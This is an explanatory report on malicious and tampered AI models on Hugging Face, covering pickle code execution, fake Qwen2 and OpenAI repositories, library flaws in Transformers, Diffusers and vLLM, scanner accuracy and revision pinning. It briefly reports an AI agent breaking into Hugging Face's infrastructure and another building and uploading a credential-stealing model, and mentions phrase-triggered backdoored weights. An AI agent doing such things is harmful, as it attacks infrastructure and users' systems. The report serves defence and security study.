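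An attacker with that token could have proposed, in the bot's name, altered files to any public repository. The owner would still have had to accept the proposal before it changed the main branch, but owners had good reason to trust the bot because its usual proposals made their models safer. An attacker could also have altered other people's models while the service was converting them. Any conversion changes the hash, so the owner would have had to compare the numbers in the original and converted files to detect the tampering.

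HiddenLayer demonstrated a possible attack, not a real one, on the service as it worked in early 2024. The weakness came from loading strangers' pickle files where their code could reach the bot's token. Loading each file in isolation, without access to the token, removes that route.

An intruder in Hugging Face's own systems might be able to change a model's files without the help of an owner or a bot. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that the company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site).

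Hugging Face's later report, which *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates to 27 July, was more definite. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company wrote that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Hugging Face also reported finding no unauthorised commits to its own software, but that finding did not cover the millions of model repositories on the Hub.

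Users who recorded the SHA-256 values of a model's files before July can check this by downloading the files again and comparing the new hashes with the recorded ones. Comparing commit identifiers would be a weaker test, because an intruder with access to the storage system could in principle replace a weight file without changing its pointer in Git, and the commit identifier would stay the same.

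## Model files that run code when loaded: the false Qwen2 models of 2026

The hidden program in the Mir2k files did nothing until a user ran a command, but other malicious models run the attacker's code when loaded. The code can be in a pickle file in place of the weights, or in an ordinary Python file in the repository. In 2026 attackers used both methods in fake versions of Qwen2, a family of open-weight language models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

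### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects from a running program and restore them later. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and Python carries them out in order. Some instructions produce a number or text, some combine values into a list, and others name a Python function and call it with values from the file.

These function calls are normally used to rebuild a model's weights. PyTorch, the library that most AI developers use to train and run models, keeps weights in tensors, which are tables of numbers. To restore a tensor from a pickle file, Python calls a PyTorch function that builds it from the stored numbers and the table's dimensions. But Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with tensors. An attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading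 the file. The commands have the same access to files, passwords and the network as the program that loaded the model. If the file also contains real weights, the model works and the user sees nothing wrong.

The security company Rapid7 found pickle-based model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the computer.

### Safetensors and the weights_only setting

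Hugging Face designed the safetensors format so that a file cannot name or call a function. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and the numbers fill the rest. For example, if an entry describes a table of 896 by 896 numbers at two bytes each, the loading program copies 1,605,632 bytes from the stated position into memory. A bug in the loading program could still be dangerous, as with any kind of file, but an attacker would have to find one first.

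Many older models exist only as pickle files, so PyTorch's developers also made those safer to load. PyTorch's loading function has a weights_only setting that, when on, allows only a short list of functions and data types, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors. Loading stops with an error if the file uses anything else.

PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, turned the setting on by default, which protects people who have never heard of it. The change also broke some legitimate programs, because older files often contain other kinds of objects alongside the weights. Users of those programs can turn the setting off, but they then lose its protection. Older versions of PyTorch still leave the setting off unless a developer turns it on. According to ThreatRoundup, the new default blocks the malicious pickle files that the security company JFrog found on Hugging Face in November 2026.

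### The false Qwen2 model of March 2026

On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face with a configuration file that described a 24-layer Qwen2 network. The repository had a 10,240-byte pickle file in place of weights, and this file opened a reverse shell on any computer that loaded it.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), written by the person who found the model, estimates that real weights for such a network would take up about 300 megabytes, roughly 30,000 times the size of the file. Even a single table of 896 by 896 numbers, based on the width given in the configuration, would be more than 150 times the file's size. A program that compared the file's size with the configuration would have caught the mismatch without any malware detection.

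The scanners on Hugging Face did not flag the file. Three days after the upload, each one showed either "No issue" or "Queued", meaning the scan had not yet run, on the model's page. Users could still download the file, and the page carried no warning. Hugging Face removed the repository after the finder reported it on 30 March.

By then the model had 108 downloads, but that number doesn't measure how many people were harmed. The repository was called lqc_model and belonged to an account named LQCTestingSpace. The name Qwen2 appeared only in the configuration file, so few people looking for Qwen2 are likely to have chosen it. Some downloads may have come from automated systems that collect or scan new models. Anyone who tried to load it with a recent version of PyTorch would probably have received an error.

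The 108 copies may not all have been the same. The owner made 12 commits in two days, and the finder took this as a sign that the attacker was still working on the code.

### Python code and trust_remote_code

A library such as Transformers includes code for common model designs. Developers who invent a new design can put the Python code for it in their own repository, where the configuration file specifies which code file the library should use. This lets people try a new model before the library supports it, but it also lets a repository's author run code on other people's computers.

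The trust_remote_code setting is the safeguard against model files that run code when loaded, and it is off by default. While it is off, the library stops with an error message if a repository needs its own code. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, quote the message from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The message links to the code, suggests inspecting it, and explains how to turn the setting on.

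Turning on the setting does not inspect the code or limit what it can do, so the safeguard depends on the user reading and understanding the code. Many people will add the setting and try again because, according to the message, this makes the model load. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't help, since the library can run the Python code before it opens the weights.

### The campaign of September 2026

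An attacker used this method on a much larger scale from September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarised an analysis by the company Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total.

The attacker presented the false models as small Qwen2 models for testing. The attacker targeted people who ran servers with graphics cards and used Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for operating AI models. If a victim allowed the repository's code to run, it started before any model loaded.

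One repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, accounted for nearly nine in ten of the downloads and had been downloaded 28,412 times by 28 October. It contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the victim's hardware to earn digital money for someone else. The script disguised the miner as part of the operating system, restarted it if it stopped, and deleted any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

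Pluto discovered the first group of repositories through backup files that the attacker had left in a test account by mistake. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints. Another 19 repositories appeared within days. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container, the closed-off environment in which many companies run models, and take over the host server. When Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

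Hugging Face's automatic checks had not flagged qwen2-tiny as a threat. Antipov explains that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not recognise what the Python code would do. Many legitimate models need a Python file in their repository, so the presence of one is not suspicious in itself.

### Downloads and infections

Pluto warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers. A download does no harm if trust_remote_code stays off.

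There is better evidence that some infections were real. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The income was about 16 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads did not lead to a miner that ran for long. However, the attacker may have had other wallets, and the reverse shells may have been worth more than the mining.

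The owner of an infected server could lose much more than the attacker earns. Removing the miner may leave a backdoor in place, so Antipov's article advises anyone who loaded a suspicious model with trust_remote_code enabled to check the whole system and replace every password and key that it could reach.

In another case, in November 2026, JFrog found a false Llama model whose files stole credentials. It concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model for an unidentified person. According to ThreatRoundup, the code ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the code had run on anyone else's computer.

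### CVE-2026-4372, the flaw in Transformers

Users who left trust_remote_code off could expect a model not to run its own code. In 2026 researchers disclosed flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that let models do so anyway.

The flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, let an attacker write a configuration file that named a second repository, and Transformers would download and run code from it without asking the user. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

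The record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which reported the flaw to Hugging Face, gave a narrower range. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), Pluto found the flaw in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, on computers that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto's range is probably more accurate, since the company traced the flaw to a particular release. Version 5.3.0 fixes the flaw in either case.

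Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025. Pluto reported the flaw in February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March. The official record came out on 24 May, and Pluto's announcement followed on 4 June. People who updated promptly had the fix more than eleven weeks before the flaw became public. As of 26 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no known attacks.

Pluto estimated 232 million downloads of the affected versions. Far fewer computers must have been exposed, because automated systems install the same library repeatedly and many computers would not have had the kernels package.

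SiliconANGLE lists automated model evaluation systems among the most exposed targets. This particularly concerns safety research, because evaluators routinely load unfamiliar models to test their behavior. A model that can run code on the test machine could steal the evaluator's credentials. In principle, it could also alter the recorded results, so that the evaluator would publish a false report about a correctly identified model.

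### The three flaws in Diffusers

On 27 July 2026 Zaban and Shani, researchers at Zafran Security, published details of three flaws in Diffusers, which has about seven million downloads a month. All three arose because Diffusers checked for custom code while it downloaded a repository but loaded the code in a later step. Any code that the later step found and the check missed would run, even with trust_remote_code off.

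| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The check and the loading step used different rules to recognise custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The repository could change between the check and the download of the remaining files |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | In three situations the check examined the wrong repository or did not run at all |

The flaw CVE-2026-44513 could affect even people who took the extra care of downloading a model and loading it from a local folder, because Diffusers then skipped the download step and the check along with it. OSV's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-44513* likewise explains that the check was in the download function, not at the point where the code loads.

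CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. Diffusers requested the configuration file before the other files and looked up the latest commit each time. A repository owner could therefore pass the check with a harmless configuration and then switch to one that called for custom code.

Zaban and Shani measured the gap between the two requests at about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could not expect to catch a particular person, but might catch someone if the model was popular. If 100,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, about 1.16 would start each second. On average, 0.35 people would be between the two requests at any moment, so a single switch would have about a 30% chance of catching at least one. People with the files already cached were not at risk. A user who asked for a fixed commit would have received both parts from the same version.

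Hugging Face fixed all three flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani date this version to 30 April, but Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) dates it to 1 May. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) notes a working demonstration of that flaw but no actual attacks.

The researchers also found a related weakness in Transformers that affects people who have turned on trust_remote_code. The library sometimes looks up the latest commit again before fetching the code, so it may run a newer version than the one the user read and approved. It prints a warning but still runs the code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

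These flaws are a good reason to limit the damage a model can do if a safeguard fails. In *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026), SecurityBrief Asia reports Pluto's advice to load unfamiliar models in an isolated environment with few credentials and restricted internet access. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. In November, the AI agent's code sent stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so a company that allowed all traffic to the site would not have blocked the upload.

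### The false OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its name on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. By 7 May a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped the site's list of trending models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this repository was an imitation and installed an information-stealing program on Windows computers.

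The owner had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The copy differed in its instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script. These steps did not involve a loading function, so neither safetensors nor trust_remote_code could have protected a person who followed them.

The imitation received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) concludes that these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The false popularity probably helped it climb the trending list, where real people would see it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer's report.

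The attacker used a look-alike name. OpenAI never lost control of openai/privacy-filter, so programs that already used that name kept receiving the real model, and the attacker had to persuade new users to choose the wrong repository. An attacker who reclaims an old name, such as sberbank-ai, doesn't have to persuade anybody, because existing programs request that name automatically.

Retiring old names would not have stopped Open-OSS, because it was a new name that anyone could register. Pinning the download to a fixed commit would not have helped people who picked the wrong repository from the start, because they would have pinned the malicious files. They needed to check the account name before the slash against a link on OpenAI's website. A hash published by OpenAI would also have exposed a substitute weight file, but not a malicious script next to a genuine weight file.

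The false Qwen2 models were cruder imitations. The account name, MENXIANGYU, does not resemble Qwen, the name of Alibaba's official account, so only the part after the slash suggested a connection. Judging by the 28,412 downloads, that may be enough when people want a small model for a quick test, although the attacker could have inflated that number as well.

### How well scanners work

Hugging Face shows the results of several malware scanners on its model pages. Protect AI, which supplies one of these scanners, has published the largest totals. The Next Web reported in *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them.

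The four million may be scans rather than separate models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, state that by April 2025 the company's database contained four million scans of 1.4 million repositories. On that basis, about 3.7% of the repositories had at least one issue, with nearly seven issues in each. An honest developer's file can have an issue if it contains a feature that an attacker could misuse, so an issue is not necessarily an attack. The Next Web also reports JFrog's much lower count of just over 100 models able to run arbitrary code.

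*DITTO* (2026), a paper on a new scanner for pickle files, defines a false positive as a harmless model that the scanner flags as malicious, and a false negative as a malicious model that it passes as harmless. A scanner can easily avoid one kind of error by making more of the other.

In November 2026 *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compared several tools on 252 harmless files and 84 files labelled malicious. Three of the results show how far apart they are:

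| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelShield | 37 (44%) | 0 |
| DynaHug | 0 | 252 (100%) |

DynaHug's perfect detection rate is of no use here because it flagged every file, malicious or not. Its baseline for normal loading came only from text-generation models, so it classified other kinds of model as abnormal. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the malicious files. One of those 37 files was harmless and had been mislabelled.

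PickleScan has the best balance of the three, but on a large hub most of its warnings would still be false. If a hub had a million harmless models and 100 malicious ones, and PickleScan performed as it did in this test, it would catch about 94 of the malicious models and wrongly flag about 63,000 harmless ones. Roughly one warning in 680 would be a real attack. The test files may be harder than average, so the real number of false alarms could be lower. The Next Web reports that JFrog's scanner eliminated 96% of false positives on Hugging Face, and a cut of that size would leave about 2,500 in this example.

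Test results are weak evidence of how well scanners detect new attacks. *DITTO* uses 92 malicious samples and 959 harmless models, and some of the malicious samples come from the same earlier collection as the 84 in the other paper. Researchers are therefore measuring their tools on a small, overlapping set of known attacks. An attacker can test a new one against the public scanners before uploading it. Both sets consist of pickle files, so the error rates don't apply to Python code like that in the September campaign.

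Some researchers load a model in an isolated environment and watch what it does. *Malicious ML Model Report* describes a harmful model that a researcher found this way and reported to Hugging Face on 5 May 2026. This approach can catch code that doesn't match any known pattern, but it doesn't catch everything, as ModelShield's 37 misses show.

### What developers do with flagged models

A scanner's warning only helps if somebody acts on it. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as vulnerable in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. They also found 419 further models based on flagged ones, and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that referred to them.

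One flagged model, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared 594 times in 449 projects. It was flagged for a pickle file that could run code when loaded. Developers may have judged the risk acceptable, or never visited the page where the warning appears. Projects that name the model also don't necessarily load the pickle file, because a repository can offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats.

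The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects for recurring patterns in how developers used these models. None of the patterns included code that verified where a model came from or made it safer before use. Developers often relied on the library's default settings or turned protections off. A search for common patterns could have missed rare checks, but the finding makes a strong case for safe defaults such as weights_only, which work without any effort from the developer.

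### Altered weights in a safe format

Loading safetensors weights in an up-to-date library with `trust_remote_code` off avoids most of the attacks described here. But the weights still determine how the model behaves, and the format does not restrict their values.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that somebody had changed their weights to weaken their safety training. The owners of these models advertise the change, but another person could make the same change and publish the result as an ordinary copy of the original.

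Hertz's team made the Kokoro speech model say words that were not in the text by changing only its weights. A malware scanner would find nothing in the altered copy because it contains no program, and a valid signature would not show that the copy is harmless.

Comparing the copy's hash with the one the original developer published would expose the copy. If the developer made the harmful change, or nobody published a hash, the user has to test the model's behaviour. Such tests can miss a model trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, because the testers would have to use that phrase by chance.

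## Pinning a revision: the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-47155

Few developers can test a model's behaviour every time a program loads it, so they test it once and then keep the files the same, usually by pinning a commit. A pin works only if every part of the model comes from the chosen commit. In 2026 a security report showed that vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, accepted a pin but could still fetch some parts from the latest version.

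### One pinned request in four situations

Suppose a developer has tested EsperBERTo-small, the Esperanto model from Hugging Face's documentation, and passes the tested commit's 40-digit identifier as the revision. Months later, the program starts on a new computer with an empty cache.

If the owner has since updated the model, the download still returns the tested files, because the old commit remains in the repository's history. If the owner has renamed the model or transferred it to another account, its history has moved with it, and the Hub redirects the download to the same commit at the new address. If the owner has deleted the model, the download fails with a 404 error, as it would without a pin.

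The pin makes the biggest difference when a stranger has claimed the old name and uploaded a model under it. An unpinned request returns the stranger's files, but a pinned request fails because the stranger's repository has its own history and doesn't contain the requested commit. Transformers then raises an error, and the program stops without loading the stranger's model. A user reported a similar error in the forum thread *How to deal with OSError?* after requesting a revision called "official" that the library couldn't find.

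A stranger can copy a model's name, description and file names, but can't choose the commit identifier, a SHA-1 hash that Git computes from the files and their history. Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, but nobody has published a way to match the hash of an existing commit. To reproduce the identifier in practice, the stranger would have to upload the original files and history, so the user would still receive the original model.

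Branch and tag names give no such protection because anyone can choose them. A new repository normally has a branch called "main", and its owner can easily add a tag called "v1.0". The table shows what a computer without a cached copy receives.

| What has happened to the model | Request for a commit | Request for "main" | Request for the tag "v1.0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has updated it | The tested files | The new files | The tested files, unless the owner has moved the tag |
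| The owner has renamed or transferred it | The tested files, through a redirect | The latest files, through a redirect | The tagged files, through a redirect |
| The owner has deleted it | An error | An error | An error |
| A stranger has claimed the name | An error | The stranger's files | The stranger's files if the stranger has added that tag, otherwise an error |

Computers that have cached the pinned files keep working in all four situations, so a company may not learn that a model has disappeared until it adds a new server.

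Pinning a revision protects against a stranger who has taken over the model's name, but not against an intruder who controls the Hub's storage, because the client doesn't check the files it receives against the commit identifier.

Developers also have to pin each call separately, because pinning only the model may combine old weights with a new tokenizer. *Silent Injection*, by the security researchers Hinds and Kammel, gives examples of safe code in which every call has its own commit identifier, including calls for datasets and single files.

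### The parts that vLLM left unpinned

An operator starts vLLM with a model's name and can add `--revision` to pin the model's files and `--code-revision` to pin Python code that the model needs. According to the official advisory, reprinted by the security company Miggo, everything vLLM loads as part of a model should come from the pinned revision, unless vLLM offers and enforces a separate pin for that part.

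vLLM broke this rule for five kinds of parts:

- Python code. Some models need code from outside their own repository. vLLM ignored the `--code-revision` setting when it loaded such code, so it could run a newer version than the one the operator had reviewed.
- GGUF files. If the operator named a single GGUF file in a repository, vLLM requested it without any revision.
- Image processors, which convert pictures into the form a network needs. vLLM didn't pass on the revision when it loaded the one for Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
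- Secondary weights. BGE-M3, a model for searching text, has small extra weight files for two of its search methods, and vLLM fetched these from the default branch.
- Subfolders of the same repository, as in Moonshot's Kimi-Audio.

The advisory's main example is Kimi-Audio, but the GGUF fault may have mattered more to some operators. A GGUF file contains the weights, so the pin did not cover the most important part of the model. With Mir2k's repositories, an operator who had pinned a commit from before 26 November, but named the file this way in an old version of vLLM, would have received the later file with the malicious template.

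### Kimi-Audio, step by step

Kimi-Audio-7B-Instruct is a language model that accepts speech and other sounds. Its repository holds the main weights and a folder named whisper-large-v3, after a speech recognition model from OpenAI. The weights in this folder turn sound into numbers that the language model can use.

Suppose an operator reviews the repository at commit A and starts vLLM with A as the revision. Moonshot later publishes commit B, which changes only the Whisper folder. When the operator next starts a server with an empty cache, this happens:

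1. vLLM's general loading code requests the main weights from commit A, as the operator asked.
2. vLLM's code for Kimi-Audio requests the settings for the Whisper part without a revision, so the client uses "main" and returns the settings from commit B.
3. The same code lists the Whisper weights as a secondary source with the revision set to "None". The general loading code accepts this, and the weights also come from commit B.
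4. The server runs a combination of A and B that Moonshot never published as one version and the operator never tested.

The operator's settings still show commit A, and vLLM raises no error as long as the parts fit together.

Changing the Whisper part could alter what the language model receives from a recording, much as Hertz's team made Kokoro speak the wrong words by changing its weights. A legitimate update could also cause problems if Moonshot had tuned the new Whisper part to work with new main weights.

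Going back to an earlier version wouldn't reliably help. If the answers got worse after commit B, the operator might check the pinned revision, find that it was still A and look for the fault elsewhere. Pinning an even older commit would replace the main weights but leave the Whisper part at B.

The flaw also weakens safety evaluations. Two teams could test Kimi-Audio a month apart and both honestly report commit A, yet have tested different models. A reader comparing their results could not tell this from the commit identifier.

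### The report and the fix

The finder first reported the flaw through huntr, a website for reporting security flaws in AI software. The evidence includes a check dated 30 April 2026. Russell Bryant, a vLLM maintainer, moved the report to a private channel on GitHub. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), an entry in its database of software flaws, is dated 10 June. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-47155* (2026), followed on 22 June.

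vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.22.0, and both records list all earlier versions as affected. That range must be too wide for some of the parts, because a version from before Kimi-Audio existed can't load it. Operators don't need to work out which faults apply to them, since upgrading removes them all.

According to the advisory, the reporter had not found a way to bypass the `trust_remote_code` setting, a way for a stranger to run code on a vLLM server, or any case of someone using the flaw to tamper with a model. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no known attacks by 23 June.

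GitHub rates the flaw's severity at 6.5 out of 10 in MITRE's record, with a high impact on integrity and a high difficulty of attack. This seems fair for attacks, because the attacker would need to change a repository that the operator already trusts. But the score measures only attacks. If a team uses pins to record which model it tested, an ordinary update by the repository's real owner is enough to make that record wrong.

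Operators who used an older version of vLLM can check the cache's record of branches for signs of the problem. If vLLM started with an empty cache and fetched everything by commit, the cache should have no record for "main". If it has one, and no other program shares the cache, some part of vLLM requested the latest version of the model repository.

A similar fault affected Hugging Face's own Transformers library, whose AutoProcessor function loads the part that prepares text, images or sound for a model. According to Transformers' *Fix AutoProcessor.from_pretrained silently dropping hub kwargs*, AutoProcessor discarded several of the user's options, including the revision, before it requested files. It was supposed to keep only the options that the next function accepted, which it identified from that function's list of named options. But the next function took most of its options through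 a general catch-all, so their names were not on the list. The developers replaced the automatic check with a written list of option names.

Both faults were easy to miss because a request without a revision is valid and returns "main". If the client had refused such requests, vLLM's developers would have seen an error the first time they loaded Kimi-Audio. The default is convenient for people trying out a model, but it hides mistakes in programs that should always use a pin.

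### How many projects leave models unpinned

Two studies by a research group in Montreal estimate how common unpinned models are. Both used SpecDetect4LLM, a tool that scans a project's Python code, without running it, for poor practices in the use of language models. It reports a model as unpinned if the code uses a name that can refer to different versions over time.

Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues examined 200 open-source projects in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (December 2025). Half were recently updated GitHub projects with more than 20 stars (users' bookmarks), and the other half came from an earlier study. They found unpinned models in 72 projects (36%).

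To check the tool, the researchers inspected 23 of its 2,472 reports of unpinned models and confirmed 22. They didn't measure how many unpinned models the tool missed, so the true share could have been higher than 36%.

In May 2026, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues published a larger study, *LLM Code Smells*. They examined 692 projects with 171,194 Python files and found unpinned models in 381 projects (55%). Unpinned models were the most common of the nine faults they looked for and made up more than half of all the faults the tool reported.

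This time they also measured what the tool missed. Reviewers labelled a random sample of files by hand, without seeing the tool's results, and found 98 cases of unpinned models. The tool caught 84 of these (86%) and wrongly reported another 13, so 87% of its reports were right. Its total of 97 is probably close to the truth because the missed cases and false reports almost cancel out. The share of projects is less certain, because one false report is enough to put a project in the wrong group.

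Many of the errors, across all nine faults, arose because the tool reads one file at a time. If a project sets the exact version in a shared settings file, the tool will treat a call in another file as unpinned.

The second sample included less popular projects, some with as few as three stars, and the researchers had extended the tool, so the increase from 36% to 55% doesn't show that developers became more careless. The reported total of 692 projects also doesn't match the description of the sample, since 500 projects from GitHub and 100 from the earlier study, minus 8 duplicates, make 592.

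Both percentages cover downloaded models as well as hosted ones such as GPT-4o, which a program can request by a moving alias or a dated snapshot. They also include any project with at least one unpinned call. The 55% is therefore not an estimate of how many projects download Hugging Face models without a pin.

Hinds and Kammel measured that more directly and got a much higher figure. They searched 50,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They classified 1,618 of these (97%) as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and 2 as safe. Their headline figure of 99% must include the partly safe group.

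Hinds and Kammel counted a call as unsafe if it used a branch or a tag, and they included calls for tokenizers, datasets and single files. A project could therefore fail to qualify as safe because of one unpinned call in an example script. They give no error rate for their scan, and they used the results to promote a free checking tool they had helped build. Even if the scan was wrong about a few hundred projects, most developers who use Hugging Face's libraries would still rely on the default branch somewhere in their code.

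### Two ways to enforce pins

Hinds and Kammel's tool is a rule for Bandit, a free program that searches Python code for security faults. Bandit has included the rule, described in *B615*, since version 1.8.6. It reports any download from Hugging Face that doesn't specify a commit, whether the code gives no revision or uses a branch, a tag or a proposed change. A team can run Bandit on each edit to the code and reject the edit until the developer adds a commit identifier.

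The rule finds missing pins, but it can't check whether another program applies one. Bandit would not have warned an operator who set `--revision` in vLLM about Kimi-Audio, because the revision was missing from vLLM's code, not the operator's. The vLLM developers could have found part of the flaw with the rule, because their code for GGUF files requested a download with only a repository and a file name, a pattern Bandit's documentation lists as unsafe. The Kimi-Audio fault would have been harder to find, because the code listed the weights in one place and downloaded them in another.

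A company can also keep one approved list of models and commits and require its programs to use it. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* contains such a list for NeMo Retriever, its software for extracting and searching the contents of documents. The list has 20 models, each with a full commit identifier. Eighteen are NVIDIA's own, so the company doesn't rely on the default branch even in repositories it controls.

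When a program looks up the approved commit of a model that isn't on the list, the function stops with an error. If a developer switches off this strict mode, the program logs a warning and uses "main" instead. To approve a new version, a developer changes the identifier in the list and repeats the tests.

NVIDIA also had to deal with other packages that download models without specifying a revision. Its code replaces the download function inside such a package with one that adds the approved commit. vLLM's users needed this kind of correction, but it has weaknesses. The replacement function doesn't use strict mode, so a model missing from the list still comes from "main". It also keeps any revision that the package has already set, even a branch. If the package has no download function under the expected name, the code logs a warning that it has not applied the pins and continues.

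Operators can also stop a server from downloading anything after its files have passed review. In its error message, the company advises people who start a server offline to put the exact revision in the cache beforehand and turn on the client's offline setting. If the code then requests a part without specifying a revision, it can only load a copy already on the machine. That copy may still be the wrong one, but later changes to the online repository can't affect it.

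### Fixes that a pin keeps out

Pinning a revision blocks good changes as well as bad ones. When TheBloke corrected a chat template, anyone who had pinned an earlier commit kept the faulty template. The same would happen if a developer found that a model gave dangerous medical advice and published safer weights under the same name. Users who had pinned the old weights would have to hear about the change, test the new version and update the commit identifier themselves.

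Most projects rarely change their models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that used downloadable models. Developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release updates, about one in seven. They changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. They also tended to add new models and keep the old ones, so the number of models to maintain grew.

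The study didn't track pinned commits, and a developer could update a pin without switching models. But a team that rarely reconsiders which models it uses is unlikely to check each one for new commits. If no one is responsible for reviewing pins, they may stay in place for years.

Automatic tools warn developers about versions of software libraries with known flaws. GitLab, for example, promotes a scanner that detects vulnerable copies of vLLM. A model's owner has no equally reliable way to reach people who pinned an old commit, and the message for a new commit may be too vague to show whether the change matters.

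The software around a model raises the same difficulty. An operator who pinned vLLM to an old version to keep its behaviour stable would also have kept CVE-2026-47155. *MHub.ai* (2026), a paper on a platform for medical imaging models, points out that pinning each package works only if every package also pins its own dependencies. The model's developer often can't control this.

The platform's developers considered it impractical to freeze their models forever, because they keep improving the shared software. Instead, they test each model before every rebuild to check that its output stays consistent. This lets fixes through and catches changes that affect the test cases, but a language model can receive far more varied inputs than any set of tests covers. For safety work, it makes sense to pin everything between reviews and to repeat the tests whenever someone changes a pin.

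### Commits that disappear

Pinning doesn't keep a model online. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that open weights let scientists run a fixed version of a model, but the owner may still update it or make it inaccessible. If the owner deletes the repository, pinned requests fail on any computer without a copy. The same happens to other users if the owner makes the repository private, because Hugging Face then shows them a "not found" error.

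Owners can also remove old commits while the model stays online. Hugging Face's Python client has a function, `super_squash_history`, that irreversibly combines a branch's whole history into a single commit.

People usually do this to save space. A model with 2.6 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 5.2 gigabytes, so ten versions take up about 52. According to *Storage limits*, Hugging Face charges for private repositories above a free allowance. In the forum thread *Unable to free up storage*, a user who expected such charges had squashed the history of several datasets to remove old versions. The reported storage didn't fall, and the user suspected that another branch still referred to the old files.

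A reply in another thread, *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, describes squashing as a tool for advanced users and says repositories are meant to keep their history. It recommends that people who don't need old checkpoints (versions saved during training) store them in a temporary repository and delete that repository when the final checkpoints are ready. This keeps the final model's history intact, but anyone who has pinned a checkpoint in the temporary repository will lose access to that checkpoint.

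Squashing can break a pin even if the model hasn't changed, because it replaces the pinned commit with one that has a different identifier. If no other branch or tag includes the old commit, a pinned request may fail even though the same weights are still in the repository. Developers can prepare by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file along with the commit identifier. If all the hashes match those in the new commit, developers can update the pin without repeating their tests.

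### Keeping a private copy

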